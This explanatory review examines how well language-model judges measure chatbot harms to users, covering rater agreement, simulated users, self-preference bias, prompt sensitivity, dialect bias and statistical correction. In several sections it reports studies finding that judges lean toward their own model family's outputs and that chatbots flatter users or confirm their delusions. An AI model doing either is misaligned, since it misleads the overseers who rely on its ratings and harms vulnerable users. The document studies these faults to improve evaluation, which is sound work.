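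Researchers can check one part of reliability without human raters by running the judge several times on the same transcripts. If its scores often change between runs, they can't closely match another rater's. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that LLM judges of generated text often gave inconsistent scores across runs, and that in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. Sharma and colleagues noticed that a separate grader they used on single replies sometimes classified responses differently for no apparent reason.

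### Clinicians rating replies

Expert raters don't necessarily agree much better. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

OpenAI doesn't give a figure corrected for chance, but we can work out a rough upper limit. If two raters call the same share of responses desirable, they will agree by chance at least half the time. Agreement of 71% to 77% then corresponds to kappas of at most 0.42 and 0.54. If both raters called 80% of responses desirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and the kappas would be only 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair", a word researchers often use for kappas between 0.21 and 0.40.

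These clinicians rated the quality of the chatbot's responses, not whether the user was at risk. Two clinicians might agree that a user is suicidal but disagree about whether the reply should have opened with a hotline number. The 71% to 77% agreement therefore doesn't show how accurately clinicians, or OpenAI's classifiers, can identify users at risk of suicide.

Disagreement of this size matters less when comparing two models. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. If their errors were random and they did not know which model had written each response, the errors would tend to hide a real difference and would be unlikely to create a large false one. But false alarms can inflate an estimate of how many users are at risk.

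### Simulated users

Clinicians and the judge can only infer a user's condition from a real transcript. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing a description of an invented user with a particular condition and having a language model play that user in conversation with a chatbot.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a system called SIM-VAIL to test chatbots with simulated users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six intentions, such as getting approval for a risky plan. Users with each of the 30 combinations talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to 10 turns, which produced 810 conversations. A judge scored the chatbot's behavior from 1 to 10 on many dimensions, 13 of which concerned mental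 health.

One psychiatrist rated a third of these conversations for how concerning the chatbot's behavior was, and the judge's scores agreed with those ratings at an ICC of 0.73. The agreement is good, but the psychiatrist was Weilnhammer, who had helped write the user profiles and select the 13 dimensions. It shows that the judge applied the criteria roughly as one of their designers would, and an outside psychiatrist might have applied them differently. Weilnhammer and colleagues call the result "strong absolute agreement", but they report ICC(3,1), which is normally unaffected by a constant difference between the judge's scores and the psychiatrist's.

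The researchers also recruited 27 doctors online, who rated single exchanges (one user message and the chatbot's reply). Only ten gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. The judge for single exchanges was a smaller model than the one that scored whole conversations. The doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with this judge's ratings, but at only 0.41 with one another. The ICC among the doctors was 0.31, so less than a third of the variation in their scores reflected real differences among the exchanges.

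Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated scores were at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. That may be true, but only 104 exchanges had ratings from at least two doctors, so the correlation between doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.56. The automated scores may not really have agreed with the doctors' ratings better than those ratings agreed with one another.

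It would not be surprising if the judge agreed with individual doctors more than they agreed with each other, since individual doctors' ratings are noisy. If their errors are independent, a correlation of 0.41 between two doctors means that even a perfect measure of their shared opinion would correlate at only about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with any one of them. The judge's 0.49 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.77 with the shared opinion, which is respectable. Two design choices probably raised agreement. The researchers picked exchanges from across the judge's whole range of scores, which included many easy cases at the extremes. They also subtracted each doctor's average rating, which removed disagreement about how harsh to be in general.

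In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), Mock, Chen and colleagues tested how chatbots treat adolescents. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. For each conversation, a judge decided which of 22 safety criteria applied and whether the chatbot had met them. One criterion is that the chatbot should ask about suicidal intent after recent self-harm.

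To check the judge, ten clinicians rated 30 conversations, three to each conversation, before seeing the automated results. Their agreement was modest (alpha = 0.55). Their ratings gave 658 three-way comparisons, one per criterion per conversation, with a few missing. In 46 of these, all three clinicians gave different answers.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the researchers chose as their judge, matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of the other 612 cases. Most of these cases were easy because the criterion plainly didn't apply. A conversation about a breakup, for example, might contain nothing about violence, drugs or eating disorders. The published counts imply that a judge that always answered "does not apply" would have matched the majority in between 81% and 91% of cases. Alpha, which partly corrects for this, was 0.63 for Sonnet overall. It was 0.66 for the 58 cases in which both the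 majority and Sonnet judged that a criterion applied, but 58 cases are very few for 22 criteria.

These figures may be somewhat too high, because they leave out the 46 cases that divided the clinicians most and because the researchers had used the same 30 conversations to refine the criteria and choose between two judges. Mock and colleagues think the clinicians' disagreements reflect real differences in clinical judgment. For instance, the clinicians had trouble agreeing on how actively a chatbot should ask about risk when its questions might raise worries that the teenager didn't have. The calibration sessions led them to think that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective.

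VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation that Mock and colleagues drew on for their criteria, takes a similar approach to suicide risk in adults. It tests whether chatbots detect the risk and respond well, and Bentley and colleagues published a human validation study of it in 2026. Because VERA-MH evaluates the chatbot's detection, a company that wants to validate a classifier of users still has to test that classifier separately.

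### What a scripted condition can and can't show

Simulated users could be useful for that test because the researchers know what condition they wrote into each one. A company could give its classifier only the transcript and see whether it identifies the condition. SAFE-Teen is especially suitable because it copies a conversation at a certain point and continues it in several ways. The teenager states a fact plainly in one version, such as having access to a dangerous substance, and in others shares only part of it, hints at it, or denies it. The underlying fact is the same each time, so researchers could measure how much a user must reveal before the classifier detects it. They can't do this with ordinary transcripts, because a reader who sees no sign of danger doesn't know whether there was no danger or the user was hiding it.

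Weilnhammer and colleagues ran two checks under known conditions. In one, they simulated mentally healthy users with the same six intentions, and the judge gave the chatbots significantly lower scores for concerning behavior. In the other, they instructed the chatbot Grok 4 to write replies that deserved either a 1 or a 10 on each dimension, and the judge typically gave the higher score to the worse reply about 98% of the time. This shows that the judge is sensitive to the behavior. But the test used only the extremes, and the difficult cases for a company are more likely to be the 4s and 5s. Grok 4's instructions also included the same description of each dimension that the judge used for scoring.

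Simulated users can't help with prediction because they have no outcomes. A simulated user with mania doesn't lose sleep, savings or a job. The language model could write that the user had been fired, but that would only show what the model predicts happens to people with mania. The researchers also decide how many of the simulated users are vulnerable. All of them are in SIM-VAIL's main set, so it can't show what share of a classifier's flags would be correct in ordinary traffic. Weilnhammer and colleagues say they designed SIM-VAIL to audit and compare models, not to predict risk to individuals.

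Simulated conversations may also be unrealistic, though the evidence on this is fairly encouraging. The 27 doctors rated the realism of SIM-VAIL's user messages 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. Clinicians also found SAFE-Teen's simulated teenagers mostly or very realistic, although no teenagers checked them. But a believable message can still be easier to recognize than most real ones. SIM-VAIL used Claude models both to simulate the users and to score the conversations, and these models may share a textbook picture of mania that many people with mania don't fit. Researchers have also measured agreement on chat logs from people whose delusions are already known, which avoid this problem but are much harder to get.

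### When more than one rating is reasonable

Some disagreement would remain even if every rater were careful and well trained. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which users complained about their spouses and the chatbot replied with verdicts such as "textbook abuse". One rater might rate the reality distortion potential "moderate" because the chatbot had heard only one side. Another might rate it "none" because the behavior described was abuse. A third might consider both ratings reasonable and choose between them more or less arbitrarily.

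Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study the third rater's problem, which they call rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the text leaves out context or the definition is vague. Researchers typically make each rater choose one label per item, then combine the choices into a single answer that they treat as correct. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking each rater instead for a "response set", meaning every label that could reasonably apply.

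A forced choice hides whether a rater thought more than one label was reasonable. Suppose that half of the raters answer "yes" to a question and half answer "no". They may all have thought that both answers were reasonable and chosen at random, in which case nobody would object to either label. Or half may have been sure of "yes" and half sure of "no", in which case half would object whichever label the judge gave. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how raters choose, forced choices reveal the sets of labels that raters consider reasonable only if the instructions fully specify what to do when several labels fit.

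Forcing raters to choose one answer can lead a company to select the worse of two judges. Imagine 100 conversations in which the chatbot may have confirmed a delusion. The answer is clearly "yes" for 20 of them, clearly "no" for 60, and reasonably either for the other 20. The human raters say "no" to all 20 ambiguous ones. Judge A does too but makes mistakes on 8 of the clear ones, so it agrees with the humans 92% of the time. Judge B gets every clear one right but says "yes" to the ambiguous ones, so it agrees only 80% of the time, and the company picks Judge A. If the raters and judges could mark every reasonable answer, and both judges recognized the 20 ambiguous conversations as ambiguous, Judge B would agree with the humans 100% of the time and Judge A still only 92%.

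Guerdan and colleagues found that this happens with real judges. They tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, and the judges selected by forced choice performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an example about toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first by the response-set standard but second to last by forced choice. Labels like reality distortion potential are probably at least as open to interpretation as the qualities rated in these tasks, which also included relevance and factuality, so the same problem seems likely to affect them.

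Response sets also let the people who use the labels decide how to treat ambiguous cases. A team that wants to offer hotline numbers might count every conversation that could reasonably be called suicidal, since showing a hotline number unnecessarily does little harm. A team estimating how often a chatbot confirms delusions might report the rate both with and without the ambiguous cases, which in the example above would be 40% and 20%. A single figure would hide that range, however well the judge agreed with the raters.

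An easier remedy is to tell raters how to resolve doubtful cases. SAFE-Teen, for instance, instructs its judge to choose the worst rating if more than one fits. Such a rule makes ratings more consistent if the human raters follow it too. But it raises failure rates, and a reader who doesn't know about the rule could mistake some doubtful replies for clear failures.

### Agreeing on a mistake

Clear rules can produce almost perfect agreement on a bad label. If the written criteria defined severe dependence as any conversation of more than 100 messages, kappa between human raters and the judge would be close to 1, but the label would measure conversation length rather than dependence.

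Real criteria are better than that, but the raters and the model may still make the same, less obvious mistake. Sharma and colleagues developed their criteria partly by having a researcher rate the severity of examples that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up, until Claude considered the boundaries clear enough. This is an efficient way to put one researcher's views into a prompt, but if those views are wrong about what dependence looks like, both the judge and a labeler who follows the same criteria will repeat the error.

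Training raters together carries a similar risk. Mock and colleagues report that their calibration sessions brought the clinicians' ratings closer together. Some of this presumably came from clearing up misunderstandings, which makes ratings more accurate, but some may have come from clinicians adopting the same answer to a question that has no settled answer. Alpha rises in both cases, and one way to tell them apart would be to give the same transcripts to people who had not attended the sessions, including clinicians from other specialties and people who had been through a similar crisis.

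Even a diverse group of raters can judge only what is in the transcript. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of conversations as showing moderate vulnerability. These were long role-plays about characters who were suicidal, hurting themselves or being abused. Most users seemed to be in control of the story, though two briefly mentioned real distress or said they were using the role-play to process trauma. A novelist and a person in despair could write much the same scene, so human raters might agree with the judge about every conversation and still be wrong about most of the users. Adding raters wouldn't correct this error, but asking the users might.

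## Systematic errors of language models used as judges

Some of a judge's errors are random. It might rate a transcript "moderate" on one run and "severe" on the next, and over a large sample the ratings that are too high roughly cancel those that are too low. Other errors are systematic. If a judge rates long transcripts too severely, a larger sample makes the result look more precise without correcting the error.

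Systematic errors do the most damage when they differ between the groups that a company wants to compare. The share of conversations that a judge flags is:

flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in two months, the difference between the flag rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Any judge that does better than chance will then understate the change but get its direction right. If either changes between the months, the flag rate can change even when the rate of harm does not. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are truly harmful in both months and the judge catches 80% of them. In the second month the company releases a chatbot that writes longer replies, and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 0.05% to 0.08%. With a million conversations a month, the flags rise from about 1,300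 to 1,600, which is far too large an increase to be due to chance.

Sharma and colleagues report a trend that could partly have such a cause. Among conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers are unsure why, but mention that different users may have been giving feedback or that people may have come to trust AI more. The newer models may also write in a style that the judge is more likely to label as distorting. Using one judge for the whole period wouldn't rule this out, because a judge's error rate can change when the text changes.

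### Preference for related models

Judges often give higher marks to text from their own model or from others in the same family. This bias is hard to measure because the text may deserve the higher marks. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models compare one another's answers, in 9,312 judgments, and measured how much better each family's answers did with the related judge than with the other three. The bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the families, and was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. A simpler measure, how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others, gave 16 points for Qwen and no bias for Yi. That measure doesn't account for quality, and Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

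In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues used a different control. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a better one may be unable to tell which is better. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judge usually still chose the wrong answer. When they reproduced four earlier studies, this inability to tell which answer was better accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured.

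Judges may also rate something differently when told who produced it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate one another's choices. No model wrote any prose, so the judges couldn't recognize a writing style. Without labels, judges appeared to prefer their own choices, but this preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between choices (at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion were one of two adjacent scores). With labels, scores were about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called the choices "your own selection" than when it called them another model's, whether or not the label was true.

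The study closest to harm labeling is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), in which judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on written criteria. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjustment for its general leniency. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe bad behavior and for those about communication and emergency referrals, and a harm classifier consists mostly of criteria like these.

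The bias also varied a lot between models and tasks. Among replies that had failed a HealthBench criterion, GPT-5 was 54% more likely to pass its own than an unrelated model's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less likely to pass its own. On programming tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 78% more likely to pass its own failures. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle risks to children, found no strong sign that judges favored their own families. Self-preference therefore seems real but usually modest, and a company can't assume that a figure for one judge applies to another.

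### Prompt wording and length

The wording of a judge's instructions can matter more than which model follows them. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of a prompt asking whether a chatbot's response was harmful. With the same judge model, the measured rate of harmful responses varied by as much as 24.2 percentage points between versions. Harmful responses are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in such tests, so the rate there would change by fewer percentage points, but a rate of 0.076% could easily double. A company that edited its prompt between two reports might mistake that effect for a change in its users.

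Another well-known bias is a preference for longer responses regardless of quality, which KC lists in *BabelJudge* (2026) among the biases that a judge's overall accuracy can hide. Most research on such biases concerns judges that choose between two responses, as Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Some of those biases, such as sensitivity to the order of the two answers, don't affect harm classifiers, which usually rate one transcript at a time. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping that order changed 55.4% of verdicts. Length could still affect harm classifiers, perhaps in the opposite direction. A judge that prefers long answers may rate them too favorably, while a judge looking for signs of harm has more chances to find one in a longer transcript.

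### Reluctance to find fault

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether language models can recognize invalid feedback on code. They had 14 models each write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours checking the feedback from six of the models.

Most judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This is hard to see from overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with exactly those two rates would be right 91% of the time, and one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Taking a majority vote of the judges reduced the largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid from 17.6 percentage points, for the worst single judge, to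 14.8, and to 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing verdicts. But because most of the judges were lenient, the vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected raised this to 30.9%.

If harm judges missed problems at the same rate, they would miss three-quarters of the harmful conversations, and the true number could be four times the reported one. The rate may not carry over, because noticing that a chatbot has told a user he is a prophet is easier than finding a mistake in programming feedback, which requires working out what the program does. The models tested are also old now, the newest being Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Jain and colleagues leave other subjects to future work.

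The other half of the result clearly doesn't apply to Anthropic's judge. If the judge had accepted only 96% of the harmless conversations that passed the screening model, it would have wrongly flagged about 4,400, nearly four times as many as it labeled severe for reality distortion. But the number of flags doesn't show how many severe cases it missed.

Safety tests suggest that judges can both overrate harm and miss it. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges overrated the harm in empty agreement, such as a reply that promises step-by-step instructions and then stops. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that six judges were better at identifying explicit harms like violence than unsafe advice in fields like finance. Reality distortion often looks more like bad advice than like violence, because the reply can be calm, well written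 and wrong. Judges may therefore miss many such cases, but a company would need to measure the share for its own labels. It should report sensitivity and specificity separately, which would also let it correct its published rates.

### One flagged message in a long conversation

Other errors are specific to conversations. One comes from how researchers combine labels on single messages into a label for the whole transcript. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 2025) introduced EmoClassifiersV1, 25 automatic classifiers for signs such as loneliness, or distress when the chatbot is unavailable. In their 28-day trial with 981 participants, the researchers ran most of these classifiers on individual messages or exchanges and marked the conversation positive if any one message or exchange was positive.

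This rule produces more false alarms in longer conversations, as the researchers acknowledge. They propose an adjusted score, which is the probability that at least one flagged message would turn up in a random selection of K messages from the conversation. If the conversation has N messages and m of them are flagged, then for conversations of at least K messages:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

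Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table shows what happens when the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, its errors are independent, and K is 10.

| Messages in a harmless conversation | Chance that the any-message rule flags it | Average adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.049 |
| 50 | 22% | 0.049 |
| 200 | 63% | 0.049 |

The adjustment removes the effect of length but not the false alarms. It also applies equally to false alarms and real warning signs, so if a user states a plan for suicide once in 200 messages, the adjusted score is only 0.05. The score is suitable for comparing how often affectionate language appears in long and short chats, but not for statements that matter even if the user makes them only once. For those, a second judge could read each flagged message in context.

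When Phang and colleagues applied the adjustment to their trial data, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed similar. This is some evidence that the link between heavy use and emotional conversations isn't just a product of the rule. They used the unadjusted scores for most of their results because those are easier to interpret.

Their analysis of ordinary ChatGPT traffic avoided the rule, and so the arithmetic problem, by having the classifier read the whole conversation at once. A judge asked whether something happened "at any point" may still find more in a longer text. Because the methods differ, rates from the trial and from ordinary traffic aren't directly comparable, even though the classifiers have the same names.

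### Role-play, quotations and reversed roles

A judge also has to distinguish what users say for themselves from what they quote or write as fiction. A user may write a murderer's confession for a novel, paste in a frightening message from a sister, or quote a cult leader to argue with him. All three texts are alarming, but they don't describe the user's state of mind.

Researchers usually deal with this in the prompt. Phang and colleagues told their classifiers to ignore the story when a user wants help writing fiction, and to ignore descriptions of images that the user wants to generate. Their general instructions don't mention messages pasted from someone else. A rule to ignore fiction can also make the judge miss real distress, because a person may describe their own despair through a character. If a company measures only how often its judge wrongly flags role-play, a judge that ignores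 all role-play will get the best score.

In the authority projection error described earlier, the judge confused who was addressing whom. It flagged users who had the AI call them "Master". The label was meant to catch cases like those Sharma and colleagues found, in which users called the AI "Master", "owner" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions.

This error could distort the estimated rate of harm as well as the count. Suppose that 60 of 100 flagged users submit to the AI and 40 dominate it, and that signs of actual harm appear in 10% of the first group's conversations and 1% of the second's. The rate across all flagged users would be 6.4%, which describes neither group. If role-play with the AI as a servant then became more popular, the label would become more common and appear less dangerous, although nothing had changed for the users who submit to the AI. A better prompt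 would have the judge first identify who gives the orders and who obeys, and then rate how severe the pattern is.

### Languages and dialects

Older systems for detecting abusive language treated some groups of speakers unfairly. According to a review in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. A widely used scoring service also rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, presumably because it reacted to words the queens used playfully. Such bias can come from human raters. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly would have the same bias.

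Modern language models understand context much better, but they still have this problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer, on matched texts in African American Language and mainstream white English. The models were about 4% less accurate on the African American Language texts. Nobody seems to have run the same test on models that judge conversations for signs of delusions or dependence, and the direction of any error is hard to guess. A judge might mistake religious or emphatic speech for mania, or miss distress expressed in unfamiliar phrasing.

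The evidence on languages other than English is stronger. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges the same material in several languages and found that their verdicts often changed with the language. Judges were least consistent in languages with little training data, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. In *IndicSafe* (2026), bilingual reviewers checked 5% of GPT-4o's safety ratings of responses in South Asian languages and agreed with them reasonably well (kappa of about 0.64). But that figure pools the languages, so the judge could still do badly in one of them.

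Phang and colleagues analyzed only English conversations, which avoids differences in the judge's accuracy between languages but leaves out many users. The human check of Anthropic's judge also used only English conversations. A company that publishes rates by country needs a separate check in each major language, because otherwise a difference between Brazil and Japan might only reflect that the judge is better at Portuguese than at Japanese.

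### How to audit a judge

The most direct test for a bias is to change one feature of a transcript and run the judge again. Researchers used this method for *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), in which they introduced possible biases one at a time and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. For harm labels, useful changes would include these:

| Change to the transcript | Should the label change? | Error the test could reveal |
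|---|---|---|
| Add 50 harmless messages | No, for reality distortion | Flagging long conversations too readily |
| Say that a friend wrote the alarming passage | Usually, for the user's vulnerability | Misreading quotations |
| Swap who gives orders and who obeys | Yes, for authority projection | Reacting to words like "Master" |
| Rewrite the user's messages in another dialect | No | Penalizing or misunderstanding a dialect |
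| Call the chatbot "Claude" or "another model" | No | Favoring a name |

People who speak the dialect should check the rewritten messages, since a clumsy rewrite can change the meaning as well as the dialect. Many of the transcripts should be borderline cases, because a small bias won't change the label on an obvious one. But the measured effect will be larger on borderline cases than on ordinary traffic, so the auditors also need some ordinary transcripts.

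The judge should first rate the unchanged transcripts twice, to show how often its verdicts change by chance. Suppose that of 500 transcripts, 10 gain a flag on the second run and 10 lose one. If 30 gain a flag and 10 lose one in the dialect version, the judge is very probably biased against the dialect. The net effect is 20 extra flags, or 4 percentage points.

A second part of the audit is to have judges from several developers rate the same transcripts. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared four judges from different developers on 300 conversations. Each pair disagreed on 10% to 22% of them, mostly where the chatbot's behavior was ambiguous. Such disagreements show which conversations people should read. Agreement is less informative, since all the judges may have learned the same mistake. Using several judges also raises a privacy problem, because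 a company's users haven't agreed to share their conversations with its competitors. The company could instead use transcripts from consenting volunteers, or run open models on its own computers.

A judge's confidence is not a reliable guide to which of its ratings people should check. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), Lail asked a recent OpenAI model to predict rolls of three-sided dice from descriptions of how the dice were weighted. The model's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the descriptions contained no useful information, but only 15 when they were nearly complete and its predictions were almost perfect.

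The third part is a fixed set of transcripts that the company rates again whenever it changes the judge or its prompt. If the old judge flags 120 of 5,000 transcripts and the new one flags 150, the company should expect its published rate to rise by about a quarter even if users' conversations stay the same. It can then rate one month's traffic with both judges and show readers where the old and new series meet. The company should not use the fixed set to tune prompts, or the judge will gradually become fitted to those transcripts. It also needs a fresh sample with human labels from time to time, since old transcripts can't show how the judge handles a new chatbot's style.

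Readers can interpret such an audit only if the company publishes the details. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for people who use language models as judges. The questions cover the model's version, the date of use, the prompt, the alternatives the researchers tried and their plans for maintaining or retiring the system.

Auditors can estimate several biases at once with a method from the UK AI Security Institute. The method, introduced in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), predicts each score from the judge, the model that wrote the text, the text's length and other features. A term for each judge shows whether it is generally harsh, and a term for each combination of judge and model shows whether the judge favors that model more than the other judges do. The method also gives the uncertainty of each estimate and helps separate consistent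 bias from noise. A later version of the paper, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (ICML 2026), adds simulations of how well judges would agree if their biases were removed. The examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large the biases of real judges are. The method can't detect a bias that every judge and human rater in the data shares.

### When Claude judges Claude

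In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, a Claude model rated conversations in which Claude had written the replies. If the judge rated replies from its own model family too leniently, the published rates are too low. The study's data can't show whether this happened, because they include no conversations with other chatbots for comparison.

The general evidence on self-preference is only mildly worrying. Pombal and colleagues found none in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on medical conversations, although Sonnet was on the panel that defined the correct answers, which tends to hide the bias. If a judge were about equally lenient toward its own model's conversations on all topics, relationship conversations would still show more distortion potential than programming ones, but the overall rate would be wrong, and so would any comparison with a competitor's chatbot.

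Leniency could also affect the trend over time. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored text that was more predictable to them, which explained much of their preference for related models. Claude Opus 4.5 may be more lenient toward recent Claude models if their text is more predictable to it than text from older ones. That leniency would tend to hide a rise in disempowerment potential, so it probably doesn't explain the rise the researchers observed.

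A direct test would start with several hundred conversation histories, each ending with a user's message. Claude and several other chatbots would reply to each one, and people who didn't know which chatbot wrote which reply would label the harmful ones. Claude and a judge unrelated to any of the chatbots would then rate the same replies, also without being told which chatbot wrote them. The table gives invented results for the share of harmful replies each judge misses.

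| | Harmful replies by Claude | Harmful replies by other chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude as judge | 35% missed | 20% missed |
| Unrelated judge | 25% missed | 20% missed |

Claude's miss rate is 15 percentage points higher on its own harmful replies than on the others'. The unrelated judge's miss rate is also 5 points higher on Claude's replies, perhaps because Claude's mistakes are subtler, so only the remaining 10 points are evidence of favoritism. With 500 harmful replies of each kind, a 10-point gap would be fairly clear, but a 3-point gap could easily be chance. Repeating the test with Claude's name visible would show whether the name makes the judge more lenient, as the labels did in the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

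Even if the gap were zero, Claude and the other judge might be wrong in the same way about what makes a good reply. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred those with more disempowerment potential. If a chatbot calls a user's husband a narcissist and every judge rates the reply as supportive, comparing the judges won't reveal the error. Human raters would have to catch it, and they could do so only if they didn't judge support the same way the models do.

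## Statistical correction when few or no true labels exist

If a company knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct its published rate without improving the judge. Epidemiologists have long done this with imperfect medical tests. But the usual methods need some conversations with trustworthy labels, and surprisingly many if the harm is rare.

### Subtracting the false alarms

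The correction starts from the previous section's formula for how often a judge flags conversations, with "observed rate" for the flag rate and "true rate" for the base rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

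true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the false alarms, and dividing by the denominator scales up what is left, mainly to account for the cases the judge missed.

Anthropic's judge rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe reality distortion potential. Nobody has measured that judge's sensitivity or specificity precisely, so the values in this table are illustrative. Sensitivity is 90% in every row.

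| Assumed specificity | Share of flags that are false | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.084% |
| 99.99% | 13% | 0.073% |
| 99.95% | 66% | 0.029% |
| 99.924% | 100% | 0% |
| 99.9% | impossible | −0.027% |

Specificity is less than 0.03 percentage points lower in the fourth row than in the third, but that is enough to reduce the corrected rate to zero. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 99.95%, halving sensitivity to 45% only doubles the corrected rate, to 0.058%.

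The negative rate in the last row means that the assumed specificity is too low, because a judge with that specificity would have produced more flags than this one did. This happens in practice when researchers estimate specificity from a few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of specificity used three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 labels, of which the judge got 91 right. With that estimate, any observed rate below 3.2% would give a negative result, which the researchers replaced with zero. The same correction would turn a rate of 0.076% into zero.

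The correction is more useful for common problems. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a related method to UK police incident logs. The model labeled 12.8% of logs as showing evidence of substance misuse, but human reviewers rejected or downgraded many of those labels, and the adjusted rate was 5.0% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 6.5%). The interval is narrow enough to show that the original figure was far too high.

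No correction works if the judge never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that there are then no flagged cases to scale up, and that only independent human labels can show how common the problem is. This applies to actualized value judgment distortion because Anthropic's judge found no cases of it.

### How many harmless conversations people must read

Suppose people read n randomly chosen harmless conversations and find that the judge flagged none of them. If the judge's false-alarm rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × f is about 3. We can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

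People would therefore need to read about 3,950 harmless conversations (3 ÷ 0.00076) without finding a false flag to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.076%. If they found one, they would need to read about 6,200 in total. Either result would show only that the flags aren't all false. Showing that at most a tenth of them are false would take about 39,500 conversations with no false flags.

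Anthropic's screening model greatly reduces the number of conversations people need to label to check for false flags. The judge never saw the conversations that the screener removed, so it can't have flagged any of them, and people don't need to read them for this check. Severe flags made up about 1.03% of the conversations that got through. Finding no false flags in about 290 harmless conversations from that group would give the same assurance as finding none in 3,950 from all traffic, and 2,900 would be equivalent to 39,500. A company could label that many, although the published check used only 50.

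The stricter standard is close to one that Pinterest uses to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) suggests correcting the published rate once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of it. Pinterest also designs its prompts primarily to limit false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable.

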